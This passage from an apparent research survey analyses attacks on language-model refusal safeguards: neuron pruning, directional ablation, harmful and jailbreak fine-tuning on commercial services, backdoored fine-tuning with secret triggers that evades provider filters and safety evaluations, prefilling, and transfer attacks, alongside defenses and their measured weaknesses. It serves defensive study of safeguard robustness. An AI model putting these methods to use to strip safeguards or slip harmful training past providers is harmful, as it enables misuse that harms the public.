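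Xie and colleagues tested DSA on nine text models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Their main attack prunes the model, deleting about 3,700 of the neurons most important to refusal. Against the original models, it got harmful answers to between 62 and 279 of the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT. After DSA, it got between 3 and 37. They also report three other attacks for two of the models. The table gives the number of harmful answers out of 313.

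| Attack | Qwen2.5 7B, original | Qwen2.5 7B, DSA | Llama 3.2 3B, original | Llama 3.2 3B, DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pruning attack | 279 | 9 | 176 | 7 |
| Pruning by a gradient score | 238 | 9 | 305 | 15 |
| Pruning with Wanda | 87 | 4 | 303 | 9 |
| Directional ablation | 299 | 289 | 133 | 17 |

The three pruning attacks choose neurons in different ways, but they all disable neurons, which is the kind of damage DSA trains the model to withstand. Two of the attacks, the gradient score and Wanda, also influenced DSA's design. Xie and colleagues tried disabling between 1,000 and 20,000 neurons in Qwen2.5 7B, and preferred 8,000 partly because it gave the best results against those two attacks.

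Directional ablation is the only attack in the table that DSA didn't prepare the models for, and it worked almost as well on the retrained Qwen model as on the original. A likely reason is that the new neurons write along the same direction as the old ones. In that case, the retrained model has many refusal neurons but still only one refusal direction, much like GLM-5.3-Flash, where three groups of weights all wrote along r. The Llama model did become much harder to ablate, but the experiments don't establish why. Ordinary safety training had already reduced harmful answers from 133 to 55, so redundancy can account for only part of the change.

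Much of the protection against pruning may also come from the extra refusal training. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B to refuse, without disabling any neurons, the main attack succeeded on at most 38 prompts, compared with 279 for the original model and 9 for DSA.

A test that repeatedly found and deleted the most important refusal neurons provides better evidence of redundancy. The original Qwen model lost a set amount of its refusal after 183 deletions, while the DSA model lost the same amount after 8,004, about 44 times as many. But the test had no control model with ordinary refusal training, and the number of neurons is a poor measure of the attacker's work. Xie and colleagues scored the neurons on 1,000 examples in less than a minute and a half, and a program can delete thousands of neurons about as easily as hundreds.

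In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) test a similar method with better controls. They find safety neurons with TwinBreak, a published pruning attack, then remove them a few at a time while training the model to prefer refusals over harmful answers. Like Xie and colleagues, they restore the neurons at the end. They report an average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 for refusals and useless answers to 1 for specific and convincing harmful answers.

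On Gemma 2 2B, their method reduced the score under TwinBreak from 0.71 to 0.23. The same training reduced it only to 0.52 with no neurons removed and to 0.50 with random neurons removed. About 60% of the improvement therefore depended on removing safety neurons during training, which is good evidence that the method does more than add refusal training.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's models also resisted directional ablation, although their training didn't include it. On three models, the score under ablation fell from 0.70–0.80 to below 0.10, and on Llama 3.2 3B it fell from 0.57 to 0.30. Spreading refusal across neurons can therefore protect against ablation too, even though it did almost nothing for Qwen2.5 7B in the DSA study. The two studies used different models and training methods, so they don't show why the results differ.

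Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also tripled the attacker's pruning rounds, and the score on the retrained models stayed below 0.40. They didn't test a stronger ablation attack, such as removing several directions at once.

### Varying how refusals begin

Spreading refusal across directions would address ablation more directly than spreading it across neurons. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) suggests that refusal lies close to one direction partly because refusals in training data tend to begin with the same words.

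The argument concerns the first word of the refusal. At the last layer, the model scores each possible next word by comparing the activation with a vector for that word. Training the model to begin with a particular word pushes the activation toward that word's vector. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful prompts toward the same vector, whereas refusals that start with many different words push them in different directions.

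Labunets measures how concentrated refusal is by its stable rank. For each harmful prompt, take the model's activation and subtract the average activation on harmless prompts. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be its singular values, from largest to smallest. These measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Then

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) / s₁²

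The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along a single direction, and 3 if they extend equally along three perpendicular directions. Ordinary rank counts every direction in which the rows extend, however slightly. A matrix with singular values 10, 3 and 1 has an ordinary rank of 3, but its stable rank is only (100 + 9 + 1)/100 = 1.1, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

The same measure applies to the first words of refusals. If each row records the first word of one refusal, the stable rank is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common word. It is 1 when every refusal starts with the same word, and 16 when refusals start with 16 different words equally often.

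All the experiments use OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In one, Labunets left the model unchanged and compared groups of 80 harmful prompts. The refusals paired with the prompts all started with the same word in some groups and with up to 16 different words in others. Groups with more distinct first words had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction reduced refusal slightly less. But the prompts also differed between groups, so the first words may not be the cause.

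In a second experiment, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings for the refusals, and compared the copies once each reached a refusal rate of about 60%. More openings again led to a higher stable rank, and ablation removed less of the refusal. This is better evidence that the openings matter, because only the refusals differed between the copies.

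The training didn't simulate ablation, so the model didn't learn this resistance from exposure to the attack. However, Labunets tested only removing a single direction. If varied openings spread refusal over a few more directions, an attacker may be able to find and remove them all with one projection. Young's results for a larger OLMo model also suggest caution, since direction-based edits left much of its refusal in place but ARA removed most of it. Labunets doubts that varied refusals alone would be a complete defense.

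### Retraining the model instead

One fine-tuning run can weaken several refusal mechanisms at once, because each training step weakens whatever keeps harmful answers unlikely. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed early on how little training this takes. In *Shadow Alignment*, they fine-tuned eight chat models from five organizations, with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on 100 harmful questions with answers. The training took less than an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). They estimated that the safety training this undid had used about 100,000 examples. The attack was also easy to prepare, because one language model wrote the questions and another wrote the answers. It also worked in other languages, although the examples were all in English.

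In the same year, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model (cited in Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*). They used LoRA, which saves computing power by training small added matrices instead of all the weights.

Developers have since designed safeguards to survive this kind of attack. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses, against nine attacks, eight of which fine-tune the model. For each combination of model and attack, they ran an automated search over 40 configurations. They kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. This limit matters because some attacks damage a model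 so badly that its harmful answers may be useless.

At least one attack worked on every model, with an average StrongREJECT score above 0.74. One of the five defended versions used ReFAT, which trains a model to keep refusing while the training process removes its refusal direction. Preparing a model for that removal therefore didn't protect it against all the other attacks. The 0.74 score is a worst case for the defender, since it comes from the most successful of up to 360 configurations per model. But an attacker with the weights can also try many configurations and keep the best.

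Hossain and colleagues also cite a review that compares developers' claims with outside tests. Developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but outside testers have found that even the best withstand only several hundred.

### Safeguards that prepare for the wrong attack

A safeguard against fine-tuning may still leave a model open to a simpler attack. Kuo and colleagues tested two safeguards against harmful fine-tuning, TAR and SEAM. TAR repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack during training, then adjusts the original weights so that the attacked model still refuses harmful requests. SEAM trains the weights so that the changes that would teach harmful answers point in the opposite direction from those that would improve harmless ones. Fine-tuning the model on harmful answers should then ruin its general abilities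 as well.

Neither safeguard prepares the model for attacks that involve no training. Kuo and colleagues tried directional ablation and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B for three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
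| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

Kuo and colleagues summarize their results as success rates of 16% to 96% on safeguarded models, up from below 10% without an attack, although TAR on HarmBench started at 29%. The highest rate came from SEAM on AdvBench, and the lowest from smaller models. On BeaverTails, ablation succeeded on 16% of requests for the 1-billion-parameter Llama with TAR and 38% with SEAM. On a Gemma model of similar size, it succeeded on 76% with TAR and 80% with SEAM. On a small Qwen model with SEAM, ablation alone succeeded on 16%, but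 adding a prefill raised this to 63%.

Kuo and colleagues' ablation figures are hard to compare with those from other studies because of how they count successes. They edited one layer at a time, which is a weaker attack than removing the direction everywhere. But they tried 96 versions of the edit on the 8-billion-parameter model, and counted the attack as successful on a request if any version produced a harmful answer. When they instead chose one version in advance using other prompts, success against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. With ten versions, all three figures were at least 70%.

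TAR was clearly harder to ablate than SEAM on the Llama models, but the size of the difference is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives the full search success rates against TAR of 68% on AdvBench and 77% on HarmBench, instead of 62% and 33%. TAR also made the model much less capable for legitimate users. Even before any attack, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 68.0% to 47.4%.

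Kuo and colleagues then added ablation to the training in a method called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It removes a refusal direction and adjusts the weights so that the edited model is less likely to give harmful answers. They tested the safeguards against ablation and against fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. The table compares the attacks' success rates on BeaverTails for Llama 3.1 8B.

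| Safeguard | Attack it prepares for | Success of fine-tuning | Success of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | Fine-tuning | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | Fine-tuning | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | Ablation | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | Both | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART made ablation less effective but did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR helped more against fine-tuning than against ablation. Combining them protected against both, but each attack still succeeded on at least 43% of the prompts. These success rates aren't comparable with those in the previous table, because Kuo and colleagues used a different judge and a different sample of BeaverTails prompts. Those changes raised the measured success rate of ablation against TAR from 26% to 83%, which shows how much a safeguard's apparent strength can depend on the evaluation.

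### How much redundancy adds to the attacker's work

None of these defenses blocks every removal method available to someone who has the weights. DSA comes closest to defending against only one method, since it stopped pruning on Qwen2.5 7B but not ablation. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's method blocked pruning and single-direction ablation on most of their models, so it should make removal harder for an attacker who only edits the weights. The studies measure this difficulty indirectly, by the number of neurons removed or the success rate of a fixed attack. They don't report how much money or time an attacker would need to restore the original success rate.

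An attacker can also choose the cheapest method, which limits how much a defense against editing can raise the cost of an attack. In a hypothetical example, editing a model costs $5 and fine-tuning it costs $20. If redundancy makes editing 40 times as expensive, or $200, the attacker can fine-tune for $20 instead, so the attack costs only 4 times as much as before. To raise the cost further, the developer has to make fine-tuning more expensive too.

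It is still an open question whether redundancy makes fine-tuning attacks harder. Xie and colleagues report no such attack on DSA models, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explicitly exclude these attacks from their threat model. DSA models may not resist them well, because DSA took less than 15 minutes of training to spread refusal through Qwen2.5 7B, and nothing in the method is designed to make that change harder to reverse with more training. A fair test would fine-tune a DSA model and an ordinarily trained model that refuse equally often, and compare how many examples and steps each attack needs.

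### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Refusal training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place. A model that learned about a dangerous subject during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, may decline to discuss it but can still answer once an attacker stops it from refusing. This is why a small amount of fine-tuning can have such a large effect. Yang and colleagues tested their models on requests about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, and left all three categories out of the 100 training examples. The examples therefore can't have taught the models the answers to those requests, and mostly taught them to stop refusing.

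Teaching a model later in training to avoid harmful answers may not remove the knowledge either. SEAM includes a step, intended as unlearning, that makes harmful answers less likely, but ablation still recovered such answers from the 8-billion-parameter model for 73% to 96% of the requests. Kuo and colleagues conclude that strong protection for open-weight models will require removing harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal.

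An alternative is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. If a model never learned how to carry out a dangerous procedure, removing its refusal direction won't reveal the steps. An attacker who retrains the model has to supply the missing knowledge, which takes more work than supplying 100 examples of compliance and may require expertise the attacker lacks.

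An attacker who has the documents that filtering removed can train the model on them or paste them into a prompt. A capable model may also infer some of the missing information from related material left in the training data. Filtering works better against harms that depend on narrow technical knowledge than against those that depend on ordinary skills. A developer can leave out papers on a dangerous pathogen and still have a useful model, but making a model unable to write fraudulent emails would also leave it unable to write ordinary ones.

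## Fine-tuning services and other partial access

A company can keep its model's weights private and still let customers change them through a fine-tuning service. The customer uploads example prompts and answers, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer then sends prompts to that copy. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, argued in a policy brief that such a service brings a closed model's risks much closer to those of an open one. It cited an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised the model's safeguards. Providers have since improved their screening, and by 2025 that attack no longer worked, though newer ones did.

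### Weakening refusal without seeing it

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the uploaded answers more probable. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimizes the loss

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

where each p is the probability that the model gives a token after everything before it. The provider's software computes the gradient of L for the weights and moves them a little in the direction that lowers L. If a feature inside the model makes a harmful answer unlikely, this weakens the weights behind that feature. The customer supplies only x and y, and doesn't need to know that the feature exists.

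A simple example shows why several refusal features may not withstand fine-tuning longer than one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each feature adds 4 to a score s, and that the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). One feature gives a refusal probability of 98%. Three features give s = 12 and are functionally redundant, since any one of them would still give 98% if the other two failed. Each training step on a harmful answer lowers every feature's contribution by η/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where η is the step size. With three features, the score starts three times as high but also falls about three times as fast, so it reaches zero in about 4.3/η steps, compared with about 5/η for one feature.

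This result assumes that the training examples activate all three features. A feature that stays inactive during training gets no gradient and can remain intact. For example, this might happen if the feature responded only to weapons and all the examples were about fraud. But the open models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned also complied with requests in categories that were not in the training data, so refusal features may not be that specialized.

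### Jailbreak-tuning on commercial services

In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) attacked the most powerful models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that customers could fine-tune at the time. They used OpenAI's service for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Google's Vertex AI for three Gemini models, and Amazon's Bedrock for Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data for harmful content, but Vertex AI did not.

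The main experiments used 100 harmful examples, mixed with many harmless ones to get past the screening. In jailbreak-tuning, the harmful examples also contain a jailbreak prompt, and the attacker uses the same prompt when querying the tuned model. Murphy and colleagues tested each model on 60 StrongREJECT requests and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 1.

Training GPT-4o on harmful examples without a jailbreak gave a score of about 0.35. Adding a harmless instruction about writing style to the examples raised the score to 0.7 or more. The most effective jailbreaks, which set the model's helpfulness against its safety training, scored 0.8 or more and came close to the maximum on every model in the main comparison. Murphy and colleagues also tried several strong jailbreaks on models they hadn't fine-tuned. Those scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others,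 so access to fine-tuning helped an attacker considerably more than being able only to send prompts.

A training job cost $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Attacking GPT-4.1 took ten minutes of engineering and less than an hour in total. The attack left general knowledge roughly intact in three of the four OpenAI models that Murphy and colleagues checked, although GPT-4.1 mini got worse after every kind of fine-tuning. StrongREJECT doesn't measure whether harmful answers are correct, so a high score shows that a model complies and answers clearly, but not that its answers would work.

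The screening did limit what attackers could upload. Amazon's filter blocked the Claude training sets without a jailbreak, though it let jailbreak-tuning through. To estimate the effect of diluting the harmful examples, Murphy and colleagues trained two Gemini models on harmful data alone, which Vertex AI allowed. These models were more harmful than those trained on the diluted data, by around 50 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash but only 10 to 20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A filter that forces attackers to dilute their data may therefore protect one model quite well but its successor only a little.

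### Attacks designed for stricter checks

Murphy and colleagues' attack had to pass only the checks that providers were already using. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (Li, Wang and Li, 2025) assumes a more careful provider that filters the data, trains in a way meant to preserve safety, and tests the finished model before releasing it. Li, Wang and Li simulated this provider with three open models of about 7 billion parameters, then tried their attack on OpenAI's service.

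The attack disguised the harmful answers in the training data and added a backdoor, so the tuned model complies with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The filters in the simulation were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. They let through at most 2.4% of the undisguised examples, but between 79% and 93% of the disguised ones.

The table gives the range of success rates across models, in percent, on two sets of harmful requests. Backdoor alignment adds safety examples with a prompt that only the provider knows. Token restriction limits how much training can change the first few tokens of an answer.

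| Models | Defense during training | AdvBench, with trigger | AdvBench, without | HEx-PHI, with trigger | HEx-PHI, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three open models | Backdoor alignment | 92.3–97.7 | 0.0 | 81.3–97.6 | 0.0 |
| Three open models | Token restriction | 97.5–99.1 | 0.4–2.1 | 95.8–97.9 | 1.5–6.6 |
| Four OpenAI models | OpenAI's own checks | 97.9–99.5 | 1.5–2.3 | 95.7–97.8 | 1.4–2.0 |

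When Li and colleagues submitted the undisguised examples to the simulated provider instead, the success rate never exceeded 16.4%, so filtering is effective against an attacker who doesn't try to evade it. The final safety test didn't alert the provider to the disguised attack because the tester didn't know the trigger. Without the trigger, the tuned open models gave harmful answers about as rarely as the originals, and in most cases more rarely.

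These success rates are probably higher than an attacker would get by making each request once. Li and colleagues tried each request five times and counted it as a success if any of the answers received the judge's highest harmfulness rating. They also tested the two training defenses separately, so the simulation doesn't show whether combining them could stop the attack.

OpenAI rejected a whole fine-tuning job if its filter flagged even one example, and Li and colleagues' early attempts were blocked. Their jobs were accepted after they tailored the data to the model they wanted to tune. They suspect that OpenAI was using each model to screen its own fine-tuning data. If so, the filter and the model shared weaknesses, and one disguise could work on both. The successful jobs cost about $6 each and took five to ten minutes.

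### Prefilled answers and the first few tokens

Some services have offered prefilling as a normal feature. It lets the customer write the beginning of the model's answer. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductions and getting answers in a fixed format. Prefilling gives the customer control over a part of the conversation that the model would otherwise write, without changing the weights or revealing anything about the model's internals.

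That control matters if safety training has mostly changed how answers begin. Because each token depends on the tokens before it, an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Training can therefore produce refusals by making harmful answers unlikely to start. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of opening its answer to a harmful request with agreement, and a 95% chance of continuing once it has. Without prefilling, it gives a harmful answer about 1% of the time (0.01 × 0.95). If an attacker writes the agreeable opening, it does so 95% of the time.

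A second mechanism would help here if it could stop an answer that had already begun. If it did so nine times out of ten, the attacker's success rate would fall from 95% to 9.5%. Adding more features that act only on the first token wouldn't be enough, because prefilling bypasses them all.

Refusals in real models don't always depend so heavily on the first few tokens. In Kuo and colleagues' tests on Llama 3.1 8B without added safeguards, directional ablation overcame most refusals, but prefilling helped only slightly. A different opening might have worked better. A developer who tests only whether refusal depends on the first few tokens may miss that it can be disabled along one direction, or the reverse.

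Protecting the first few tokens more strongly can also leave the rest of the answer open to attack. Li and colleagues' version of token restriction constrained the second to fifth tokens 20 times as strongly as later ones, but their attack still worked because it put the harmful content later in the answer. A provider also gains less by withdrawing prefilling if customers can still fine-tune, since training can teach a model to write an opening that agrees to the request on its own.

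Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. In 2025 it still offered the feature, except in extended thinking mode, where the model reasons before it answers. Laravel News' *Claude Opus 4.6 adds adaptive thinking, 128K output, compaction API, and more* reported in 2026 that Opus 4.6 no longer accepted prefilled answers. Requests with prefilled answers also return an error on Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic recommends using the system prompt instead.

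### Token probabilities

Prefilling lets an attacker control part of the answer, while token probabilities show how close the model came to giving a different one. In the invented model above, three refusal features give a score of 12, and the chance that the model doesn't refuse is about 6 in a million. If a prompt suppresses one feature, the score falls to 8 and that chance rises to about 1 in 3,000. An attacker who sees only text gets a refusal almost every time in both cases, and would need thousands of answers to notice the difference. Token probabilities could reveal the 55-fold increase in a single response.

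That feedback would let the attacker defeat the features one at a time, as in the worked example near the start. Access to token probabilities may therefore remove more protection from a redundant model than from a model with one mechanism, which had less protection to begin with.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, review attacks that use these probabilities. They find that the attacks compete well with gradient-based ones and need less access, but may become weaker when an API doesn't expose the probabilities. Returning only text would remove this feedback, unless a customer can work out the probabilities from another feature of the interface.

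### Exposure and redundancy in the fine-tuning studies

The fine-tuning studies provide strong evidence that the closed models were vulnerable to fine-tuning, but weak evidence about why. Murphy and colleagues and Li and colleagues had no access to the closed models' activations, so they couldn't check whether refusal depended on one direction. Neither study compared models that differed only in how many refusal mechanisms they had. The results would look the same whether the training removed one mechanism, removed several at once, or bypassed them.

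Li and colleagues' results fit the last possibility best. Their tuned models still refused nearly all harmful requests when the trigger was absent, so at least one refusal mechanism must have survived training. The trigger may suppress that mechanism or lead the model to produce harmful answers in spite of it. Comparing the activations of the tuned open models with and without the trigger could help distinguish these explanations.

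Murphy and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that worked better as ordinary prompts tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning. This hints that prompts and training act on the same mechanism, but some wordings may instead be persuasive in general. Murphy and colleagues had few data points and warn against relying too much on the pattern.

Redundancy might help more in a fine-tuning service than on an attacker's own hardware, because the attacker has to get the training data past a filter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the filter misses each harmful example with probability 0.95 and that the service rejects the job if the filter detects even one. If the attack needs ten harmful examples, the job gets through with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If redundancy raised the number needed to 100, the probability would fall to 0.6%, and the expected number of submissions would rise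 from fewer than 2 to about 170. Someone who had downloaded the weights would only have to write or generate 90 more examples.

That calculation treats the filter's mistakes as independent, which they aren't when the attacker has found a disguise that the filter consistently misses. All 500 examples in each of Li and colleagues' final OpenAI jobs passed the screening. Against such a disguise, redundancy would do little to help the filter catch the attack, even if it made the model harder to train. Nobody has yet measured how many more examples a redundant model would need, either, and the simple gradient calculation suggests that it could need no more.

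### What a provider can filter, test and withdraw

A provider has several chances to stop a malicious customer, and each can fail. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) lists three common ones: filtering the training data, evaluating the tuned model, and moderating its use. Filtering can miss harmful data that looks innocuous, and evaluation can miss a backdoor that makes the model misbehave only when it receives a trigger. Moderation during use has a better chance of catching a backdoor, because the attacker has to send the trigger and receive the harmful answer through the provider's servers.

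OpenAI evaluates a tuned model in 13 categories, including violence, self-harm and advice on illegal acts. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a model with too many failures in any category can't be deployed. OpenAI then tells the customer which categories the model failed, and Microsoft did the same on its Azure service in 2025. This feedback helps an honest customer correct a dataset, but it also shows an attacker what to change before trying again.

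The provider can change these tests after an attacker has learned to pass them. It can also repeat them on models it has already approved, since it still holds those models. But changing the tests can cause problems for honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reported that a dataset about data analysis had passed the checks once and later failed with the same settings. According to a reply, OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

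A provider can also act against individual customers. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes holding back an answer while further checks run, and blocking a user's access after a serious violation. These measures make repeated attempts riskier. The $6 and $50 paid for training jobs in the experiments don't include the possible loss of an account or the work of designing an attack that passes the filters.

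The provider can even end the service. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning jobs from organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. It plans to remove fine-tuned GPT-4 on October 23, 2026. It plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions on January 14, 2027, although some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that.

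Murphy et al. and Li et al. attacked these OpenAI models, so their experiments will soon describe a service that most customers can't use. OpenAI didn't connect the closure to safety in its notice, and the decision doesn't affect the services that Google and Amazon run.

Providers can also narrow other kinds of access after release. Anthropic, for example, has restricted customers' ability to edit the conversation around a model's recorded reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says this is meant to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. The restriction applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2, but only to new accounts on some other models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

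A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control the copies people have already downloaded. When OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, ordinary customers can no longer use it, but an edited copy of Llama 2 will run for as long as someone keeps the file. Even a provider that hosts its own model can't take back harmful answers an attacker has already received.

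## Attacks prepared on an open model and used on a closed one

An attacker who can only send prompts to a closed model can still develop a prompt on an open one, using the open model's activations and gradients, and then send it to the closed model. This is called a transfer attack, and the open model is called the surrogate. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, searched for text that reduces activation along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B, an open model. When they added one such text to harmful requests, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 76% of them.

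The attacker runs the search on their own hardware, so the closed model's provider can't see or limit the many queries it takes. The finished attack may need just one query to the closed model for each harmful request. But the attacker gets no feedback from the closed model during the search, and the attack works only if text that suppresses refusal in the open model also suppresses it in the closed one.

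### How one prompt can suppress refusal in two models

Two models can learn the same concepts without storing them along the same arrows. Suppose, though, that one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's. If h_S(x) is the surrogate's activation for a prompt x, h_T(x) is the target's, and Q is the rotation, then

h_T(x) = Q h_S(x)

If the surrogate's refusal direction is r, the target's is Qr, because rotating every activation also rotates the difference between their averages. Rotations preserve lengths and angles, so they preserve dot products too:

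(Qr) · h_T(x) = (Qr) · (Q h_S(x)) = r · h_S(x)

A prompt that lowers the surrogate's activation along r therefore lowers the target's along Qr by the same amount. The attacker doesn't need to know Q, or even that the target has a refusal direction. In real models the match is approximate at best, and it may hold for ordinary prompts but fail for the odd text that attacks produce.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) looked for rotations between the activations of open models with different architectures. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and a second model on the same harmful and harmless prompts, and found the rotation that best matched the two sets of activations. Then they used it to map Llama's refusal direction into the second model, and removed that direction there. Of the second models, Falcon-Mamba and RWKV-6 have no attention and carry information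 forward from earlier tokens in a running state, while Zamba2 combines both designs. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

| Model and place of removal | Nothing removed | Llama's direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, running-state layers | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
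| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

Removing Falcon-Mamba's own refusal direction gave 41.5%, so Llama's direction worked about as well. The evidence for RWKV-6 is weaker because removing a random direction also stopped it from refusing many requests.

Bosco and Srinivasan fitted a rotation between Llama and Falcon-Mamba to harmful and harmless prompts, leaving out one kind of harm for testing. On the hardest category left out, a harm detector carried over from Llama scored 0.75, close to the 0.78 of Falcon-Mamba's own detector, where 0.5 is chance. This is better evidence that the models share a refusal direction than the paper's argument that a rotation can't invent one. That argument is slightly too strong, because fitting a rotation to harmful and harmless prompts tends to line up the difference between those two groups even if the models have little else in common.

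Finding the rotation requires activations from both models, so this is not an attack on a closed model. The results still make the assumption behind transfer attacks more plausible, at least for open models of around 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on each model's activations and used it to rank prompts by how strongly they pointed toward refusal. The rankings were similar for most pairs of models, with a correlation close to 0.9.

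The correlation of 0.9 overstates the agreement, because the prompts included both harmful and harmless ones. If half were harmful, two models that told the groups apart but ranked the prompts within each group at random would have a correlation of 0.75. Reaching 0.9 would take a correlation of about 0.6 within the groups, which is still considerable agreement about how the harmful prompts rank.

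### An attack aimed at the surrogate's refusal direction

Huang and colleagues' method, IRIS, changes only the goal of an existing search method, such as GCG or AutoDAN. AutoDAN starts from a hand-written jailbreak and repeatedly varies its wording, keeping the versions that work best. Both GCG and AutoDAN normally look for text that makes the surrogate likely to begin its answer with a stock phrase of agreement.

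IRIS adds a penalty that grows with the surrogate's activation along its refusal direction, so the search favors text that keeps this activation low. It also replaces the stock target phrase with the answer the surrogate gives once the refusal direction has been removed. Only the penalty directly tests whether the shared mechanism matters. On the surrogate, Llama 3, GCG succeeded on 2% of requests. Adding the penalty raised this to 50%, and changing the target answer as well raised it to 58%, so most of the gain there came from the penalty.

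Huang and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately on the closed models, so the next table shows their combined effect. All the attacks used Llama 3 as the surrogate and AutoDAN as the search method. For the "one suffix" columns, they made 50 suffixes (pieces of text to add to a request), chose the best and used it on 50 new requests. For the "own suffix" columns, they used each suffix only on the request they had made it for. The figures are percentages of requests that got a harmful answer.

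| Target | One suffix, AutoDAN | One suffix, with IRIS | Own suffix, AutoDAN | Own suffix, with IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 76 | 2 | 54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60 | 86 | 6 | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 14 | 52 | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72 | 90 | 2 | 56 |
| Llama-3-RR | 34 | 46 | 16 | 28 |
| Mistral-RR | 70 | 56 | 28 | 18 |

IRIS raised attack success on every closed model Huang and colleagues tested, whichever way they used the suffixes. It also raised success on Llama-3-RR but lowered it on Mistral-RR. Both are open models with a defense called circuit breakers, which redirects the activations associated with harmful answers.

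Some of these differences are uncertain because the test used only 50 requests. On GPT-4o, the rise from 56% to 76% means 38 successes instead of 28. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true gain could be from 2 to 38 points. The 38-point gain on GPT-4 is well outside its margin of 17 points, but the 14-point drop on Mistral-RR is within its margin of 19 and could be due to chance. IRIS combined with GCG instead of AutoDAN succeeded on 90% of requests to Mistral-RR, so that model isn't immune to attacks aimed at Llama 3's refusal direction.

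These margins don't account for chance in the search for suffixes. Each figure in the "one suffix" columns depends on a single suffix, and the quality of the suffixes varied a lot when Huang and colleagues repeated GCG with different random seeds.

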